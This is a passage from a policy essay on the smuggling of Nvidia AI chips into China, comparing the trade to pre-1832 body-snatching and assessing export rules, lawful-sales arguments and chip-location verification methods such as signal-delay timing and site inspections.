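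The price rise since September is harder to explain. About two-thirds of it had happened by 9 November, but Washington did not announce its rule on rented computing until the 16th. Downing and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, both reported that around the 9th Nvidia told cloud companies abroad that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from customers outside China. This would push Chinese companies from renting towards smuggled chips, and the added demand would raise the price. Greg Lui's arrest and Willy Sun's guilty plea in early October may also have raised it by frightening suppliers. If demand was the main cause, smuggling probably increased, while a loss of suppliers would have reduced it. The price alone does not show which effect was larger.

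Outside China the November rule had the opposite effect. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia began looking for American tenants, and rents dipped. The tighter rules thus produced a small glut outside China and a deeper shortage inside it, and smugglers earn the difference between the two prices.

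The rule's new licence requirements for five countries make these chips harder to move. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. But Shalev reports that the Commerce Department had assigned export-control agents to guard its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Chinese chips

Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips can buy domestic ones, mainly from the telecoms company Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that chips made in China provide nearly a third of the computing available to Chinese companies. CNAS averaged several forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 and got the equivalent of about 390,000 Nvidia H200s.

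Huawei's best chip at the start of 2026, the Ascend 910C, has about 60% of the H100's performance. Huawei plans to release a chip close to the H200 at the end of 2027, more than three years after the H200 itself. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and more connections between chips. They also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

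Opinions differ on how good a substitute this is. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told the news agency AFP that Nvidia's chips make top-level work faster and easier "but they are no longer the only path", China Money Network reported. In the same article, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, said Chinese companies still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

The black-market prices support Su, at least for the most demanding work. Nobody would pay more than five times the American price for a B300 server if a Huawei system could do the same job at an ordinary price. Even state-owned China Telecom seems to have found Nvidia's chips worth the trouble, since Tom's Hardware reported B300s in its network. But the prices reflect only what the keenest buyers will pay, because companies content with Huawei's chips have already left the market for smuggled ones.

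### Renting abroad

Rented computing has been the larger substitute, at about a million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures. It was generally lawful until November 2026. An investor told AFP that chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

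The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Small rentals are still possible, but a company cannot stay under the rule's threshold by spreading a large job over several sites, because linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The licence requirement also applies if an owner bought the chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

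Chinese companies have already started to lose capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad.

Chinese companies need chips in China to train models there, so this tightening could increase smuggling more than the H20 ban did. If they tried to replace a tenth of their rented computing with smuggled chips, they would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for the total smuggled in 2025. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because existing rentals can continue without a licence until mid-February 2027.

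### Wax models and Paris

London's anatomists had substitutes for stolen bodies too. Guy's Hospital hired the sculptor Joseph Towne in 1826 to make wax models of dissected bodies. The models lasted for decades and did not smell, but students could not dissect them or practise operations on them. Guy's was still paying for bodies in the 1850s, so Towne's models evidently supplemented dissection rather than replacing it. A substitute this limited does little to make demand elastic, so anatomists who needed to teach dissection had to pay whatever the resurrectionists asked.

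Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's than wax models were for corpses. They do the same kind of work, though they are slower and harder to use, and they improve from year to year. Demand for smuggled chips may therefore be fairly inelastic over a few months, while a laboratory is in the middle of a project, and more elastic over several years, as it adapts its software and Huawei catches up. If so, a crackdown would make smuggling more profitable at first and less so later.

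Studying in Paris was closer to renting chips abroad. The student used bodies there and came home with the skill, just as a Chinese company can use chips in Johor and download the finished model. Paris made demand for bodies in London more sensitive to price, because a student who thought eight guineas was too much could go there instead. The College of Surgeons made Paris a weaker alternative with its rule about learning surgery at home.

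The November rule does much the same to renting. With fewer alternatives, Chinese companies will probably want more smuggled chips at any given price and cut back less when the price rises. In Becker and colleagues' model, tougher enforcement under these conditions sends more money to smugglers. Closing the rental route may still reduce China's total computing power, if smugglers can replace only part of what it loses. But it also makes smuggling a more attractive business, and the rule will need to be accompanied by more border enforcement.

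### Would lawful sales end the smuggling?

People who want Nvidia to sell more chips to China are in effect proposing the remedy of the 1832 Anatomy Act, a larger legal supply. They argue that legal sales would take customers away from smugglers, and that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology instead of funding the development of a rival. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has pressed the dependence argument hardest, warning that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives. He has an obvious interest in selling the chips, but that does not make the argument wrong.

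As evidence of displacement, the advocates can point to the collapse of London's grave robbing after the Act and the apparent fall in black-market demand in July 2025. The $18 billion worth of H20s also shows that Chinese companies will buy huge quantities of lawful chips, even weakened ones, when both governments let them.

Opponents can accept all of this and still object to lawful sales as the remedy. Parliament wanted to supply surgeons with bodies, but Washington wants to keep computing power from China, and a licensed chip provides as much of it as a smuggled one. On this view, ending smuggling through lawful sales would defeat the purpose of the export controls.

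The available estimates support the opponents. CNAS calculated that the January 2026 rule, which caps sales to China at half of American sales, could allow about 900,000 H200s, more than twice its figure for Huawei's annual output. Even if sales on that scale had eliminated all the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, China would still have made a net gain of about 420,000 H100-equivalents.

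The theory is even less encouraging for advocates of lawful sales. In Hsiang and Sekar's formula, each extra lawful unit displaces at most one illicit unit, and usually less. Displacement alone therefore cannot reduce China's computing power, and at best leaves it unchanged. If the aim is to hold back Chinese AI, the case for lawful sales has to rest on dependence.

Chinese buyers face a real shortage of chips, though they have many ways around it. They would not pay over $3 million for a $550,000 server if they could easily get what they needed elsewhere. These prices are good evidence against the strongest form of the advocates' reply that denial is failing anyway because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them and increasingly make their own.

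Beijing's conduct is the opponents' best evidence on dependence. It restricted the H20 after Washington lifted its ban on the chip, and it has kept most of the licensed H200s off the mainland. A government that turns away American chips to protect its own industry is not going to let its companies become dependent on them. The advocates can answer that Chinese companies were buying H20s freely until the ban, and that Beijing learned from it not to rely on American suppliers. The order of events fits this account, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the controls, so it would probably have limited the dependence at some point anyway.

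The advocates' more modest proposal is less vulnerable to these objections. Nvidia could sell only older chips, in numbers small enough to replace smuggled ones without adding much to the total supply. Huawei would lose some customers, and the best chips would stay restricted. Opponents can answer that a laboratory can train a strong model on many older chips, and that the buyers now paying most want B300s, which licensed H200s would not replace. Setting the right number would also require a much better estimate of smuggling than anyone has.

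Regardless of either argument, lawful sales give Washington more information about who has the chips. It knows roughly how many licensed H200s ByteDance has, and the exporter has to name the remote users, but it knows almost nothing about who bought the smuggled B300s. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, complained to Kessler in July that official guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves.

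The government has not chosen between the two positions. In its press release on the November rule, BIS commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world "for legitimate commercial purposes" and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security.

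## Means of detection: how easily each trade can be found out

Any limit on chip sales to China depends on somebody noticing when chips get past it. Smuggled chips ought to be easier to detect than stolen corpses were. A body could come from any churchyard, and after a few weeks of dissection nobody could recognise it. Advanced chips come from a handful of makers, carry serial numbers and run for years. But the smuggled ones end up in China, where American inspectors cannot search for them.

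| Stage | Stolen bodies before 1832 | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Any recent grave | A few makers, which record each sale |
| Transport | A few days at most, with a telltale smell | Months if necessary, in ordinary-looking crates |
| Sale | A small number of anatomy schools, all under British law | Many resellers, then buyers in China, where the purchase is legal |
| Use | Dissection destroys the evidence within weeks | Years of work in large groups that need power and cooling |

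### From the source to the user

Nobody could watch every grave, since London alone had well over a hundred parishes. A gang that filled in the hole neatly left little to see, so the theft went unnoticed unless a watchman caught the men digging or somebody opened the coffin.

The first sales of a chip are much better recorded than those of a corpse. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, customers buy from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or through distributors, only a few of which are large. The distributors rarely deal with the firms that will use the chips, and instead supply resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world. An investigator can therefore trace a chip fairly easily through its first sale or two, but less easily after that.

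A corpse was riskier to transport than a server is. It had to be moved at once, and its smell could reveal it, as happened at Liverpool in 1826. A server can be kept in a warehouse until the authorities lose interest. Servers are also small for their value. The 74 that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case would have cost about $40 million in the United States, and one or two lorries could have carried them. A customs officer who opens a crate can't tell by looking at the server whether its papers are false.

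Chips should be easier to find than corpses once they arrive. A cluster of ten thousand chips stays in one place for years and draws electricity the whole time, so it would be very hard to hide from a determined inspector. In China, though, the owner has no need to hide it from the local authorities. Signs of a large data centre there may help analysts estimate how many chips were smuggled in, but they do not help anyone recover them.

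Electricity is more useful as evidence at the site where the chips are supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that an inspector does not need to know the exact number of chips a customer bought, because a building that obviously cannot hold them is suspicious enough. In the Taiwanese case, the supposed user did not have the power for 130 servers. This check works best on big orders, since almost any data centre could plausibly run 50 chips.

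### Whom the law can reach

Stolen bodies came from many places but went to a few well-known buildings. A magistrate in the 1820s could have looked for them in any London dissecting room in January. Magistrates rarely did, so until the convictions of 1828, official tolerance protected the anatomists more than concealment did.

Chip makers are easy to find, but the buyers are beyond the reach of American authorities. American law extends to foreign resellers on the principle that "the law follows the goods". The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but a criminal trial requires an arrest or an extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company's records may also require that country's cooperation. Beijing has little reason to help, because a buyer in Shenzhen has broken no Chinese law.

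Washington therefore has to put most of its pressure on sellers. But when a distributor or reseller passes chips on, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for the diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it. Under the Bureau's guidance, warning signs oblige exporters to ask questions, and they must not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. Even so, sellers face less legal risk if they know less about where their chips go.

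This gave legal weight to what Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that, after 11 hours of questioning, he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. A Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia, which may settle who is to blame. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would require the company to preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

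### Checks before a chip leaves

Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts. For risky orders, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that they also identify the owners and directors, search corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies, and check that the order fits the buyer's business. A property company ordering AI servers would fail that last check, but a front with a real cloud business might still pass, especially if its ownership records were incomplete.

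The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a stronger check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also covers resale between companies inside those countries, and it lets the commerce secretary add more countries after consulting other officials. The exemption for American companies extends to their foreign subsidiaries, but applies only if the exporter reports the transaction. The Bureau is taking comments for 60 days, until mid-January 2027.

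Until November, a smuggler using Malaysia had to deceive only the seller. Now someone must first apply to the government and name the user, and officials can refuse. Even if they approve a false application, they have a record that they can later check against the data centre.

Smugglers could still get round the rule by buying through an American front, as prosecutors say some already have, or by sending chips through a country that is not on the list. The Bureau threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This is a sensible use of American power, because Malaysian officials can enter a warehouse in Malaysia, whereas American officials generally need permission. The threat will work only if a government values American chips and trade more than the business smuggling brings.

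### Finding chips after delivery

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates several ways of checking whether chips are still where they should be. The ratings are its authors' judgements and do not come from trials against real smugglers.

| Method | What happens | How a smuggler might cheat | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Auditors follow a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Forged papers | Low |
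| Video inspection | Staff or fixed cameras show the servers live | AI-generated video | Medium |
| Visit to the site | Inspectors compare serial numbers with the records | Dummy servers | High |
| Random return request | The owner must send a particular chip to an American office within 24 to 48 hours | A replica, or another chip with the right label | High |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Relays, fast private cables or hacked servers | High |

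The high rating for site visits seems too generous given the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that the company name its representatives beforehand, and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival, confirm that the machines work, and look for tampered labels. A stronger check would be to verify a working chip's identity using the secret key built into it.

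Return requests can expose a large diversion with a small sample. If a company has diverted a fifth of its chips and officials ask for 20 at random, the chance that it still has all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If it has diverted a tenth, the chance rises to 12%. The request would not greatly burden honest owners, who already remove failed chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

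To run this lottery, the Bureau would need a register of who owns each chip. Export filings record what companies have shipped but not what they have now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. The Bureau already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one special approval programme, and it could apply that requirement more widely.

Inspectors who rely on registers, however, can miss whatever is left out or falsely recorded. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting declared nuclear sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Even a perfect list of registered data centres would not lead an inspector to the unregistered ones. In the anatomy inspectors' returns, a body with false papers looked like any other.

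Refusing support to owners of smuggled chips costs the government little, but it probably does them limited harm. At a 0.45% annual replacement rate, the owner of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, which is only a nuisance. Losing Nvidia's engineering and software support could hurt more. Owners who request repairs also risk exposing their chips' serial numbers.

A stronger measure would be to build chips that stop working without regular remote approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that this would discourage diversion, because a diverted chip would be useless without approval. It would also let whoever controls the approvals switch off honest customers' computers, so foreign buyers have good reason to be wary.

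### How signal delay limits distance

In 2024, nobody could know where an exported chip was or who owned it, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The most discussed remedy is location verification, which uses technical means to confirm roughly where a chip is after its sale. The leading method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The key shows which chip is answering, and the number prevents the owner from preparing the answer in advance. The server times the round trip and calculates

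maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets the answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even at the full speed of light, a signal could travel at most 1,500 kilometres each way in 10 milliseconds.

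A fast reply can rule out China, but a slow one doesn't prove that a chip is there, because internet traffic takes roundabout routes and waits in queues. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might also take 26 milliseconds to reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that timings from several landmarks narrow down the location, because the chip has to be within the distance that each timing allows.

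*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a related method on real chips. It combines network timing with a physical fingerprint, a pattern of tiny delays inside the chip that differs from one chip to the next. Using 167 landmarks, the method placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a B200 to within 44 kilometres. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two chips, and the method is meant for owners who cooperate.

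*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes locating chips by timing as fairly imprecise. That matters little for export controls, since enforcing them usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in. With an error of 270 kilometres, a chip in Shenzhen could appear to be in Hong Kong, but not in Kuala Lumpur. Morrison Foerster notes that American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China anyway.

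Cheating is a more serious objection. A smuggler could slow a chip's answers to hide its location, but this would achieve little if a failed test led to an inspection. Speeding them up would help him more. If officials accepted any answer that arrived in under 40 milliseconds, to allow for bad connections, a fast private cable might let a chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Malaysia. The chip could not pass a 10-millisecond test, so landmarks have to be close to the approved sites. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat even that test by putting the key in a computer near the landmark.

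The chip's own software may be another weak point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that chip makers could add location checks through a software update in about a year, and reports that a rough prototype already works on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the H100's protection against reinstalling old software is probably not secure enough, and that new chips may be necessary. Both may be right, because an update could soon help honest data centres prove where their chips are, but stopping an owner who can physically tamper with the chip is much harder.

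Cost is not a good reason to reject the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, drawing on the same original study, puts the cost of the landmark servers alone at up to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about the price of four B300 servers on the Chinese black market in late November.

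The method also cannot detect a chip that is switched off, and smugglers generally divert chips before anyone installs them. To catch these diversions, someone has to expect each chip to report from its intended destination by a certain date, and investigate if it does not.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the Bureau's audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to continue checking customers' sites after delivery. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg observed that this is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

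Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. If all of them were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Owners of chips that have already gone to China are unlikely to enroll them voluntarily.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that Congress has been considering adding to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security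 Act, and the final text of the defence bill was due in December.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the location-tracking mandate people often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic audits at the customer's site as well as technical measures. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the Act without using signal timing to locate chips. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording supports this reading.

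The committee also lengthened the deadlines. The department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the Act became law this December, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, and the department would no longer have to require them.

Rehman's best criticism is of the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring in borrowed or dummy servers. At least some visits therefore need to be unannounced. Rehman also objects that the Act allows but does not require the department to record every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, inspectors would have trouble knowing what should be in the building.

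The most useful provision may be the one requiring companies to tell the Bureau when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, or when there was evidence of tampering. A chip that stopped responding would then be grounds for an inquiry rather than just missing data.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review interview). Foster wants the bill to pass, and he says Nvidia never put this in writing. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own tool make it hard to believe that basic tracking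 is infeasible. It is fairer to call the tracking untested, at least against owners who try to cheat.

### Who would follow up the alarms

These methods only produce warnings, which the Bureau has to investigate while also handling licences and many other controlled goods. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole Bureau in the 2027 financial year, compared with the $191 million budget that CNAS had wanted to increase. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that even $450 million would not close the gap, which it attributes to outdated technology as well as a shortage of money.

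At the asking prices of late November, the smuggling premium on about 170 B300 servers would equal the Bureau's entire requested budget. Even with more money, the Bureau would need time to hire and train investigators, and under the November rule it must now also review licence applications from five more countries. If officials rush these reviews, the licences could make doubtful shipments look legitimate.

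*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that private auditors, accredited by the Bureau, do much of the checking. No accreditation system exists yet. Auditors could visit many more data centres than the Bureau can, but if exporters choose and pay them, they will have a reason not to check thoroughly. Guy's Hospital's payments to Alfred Feist for his certificates show the risk of that arrangement.

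### Prevention or discovery

Licences and customer checks can stop a chip before it leaves. Most other tools detect smuggling afterwards, when the chip may already be in China and nobody can make the owner return it. Late detection can still prevent further shipments, because large-scale smuggling depends on repeated orders through the same companies.

Suppose a front company diverts the same number of servers every month for two years, about as long as the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran. If inspectors discovered it after three months, they would prevent seven-eighths of the diversion. The smugglers could set up another front, but if each new one took three months to set up and operated for only three months before inspectors caught it, the smugglers would still lose half their volume. Quick discovery would also make it harder to recruit executives and brokers with careers to lose.

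Better detection would therefore prevent much smuggling, if it were fast and sellers stopped supplying a company as soon as it failed a check. It would probably work best against large schemes, which need big orders and well-placed insiders, and worst against people who buy a few dozen chips from a reseller and carry them across a border. It would do almost nothing about the chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install an update that reports the chips' location.
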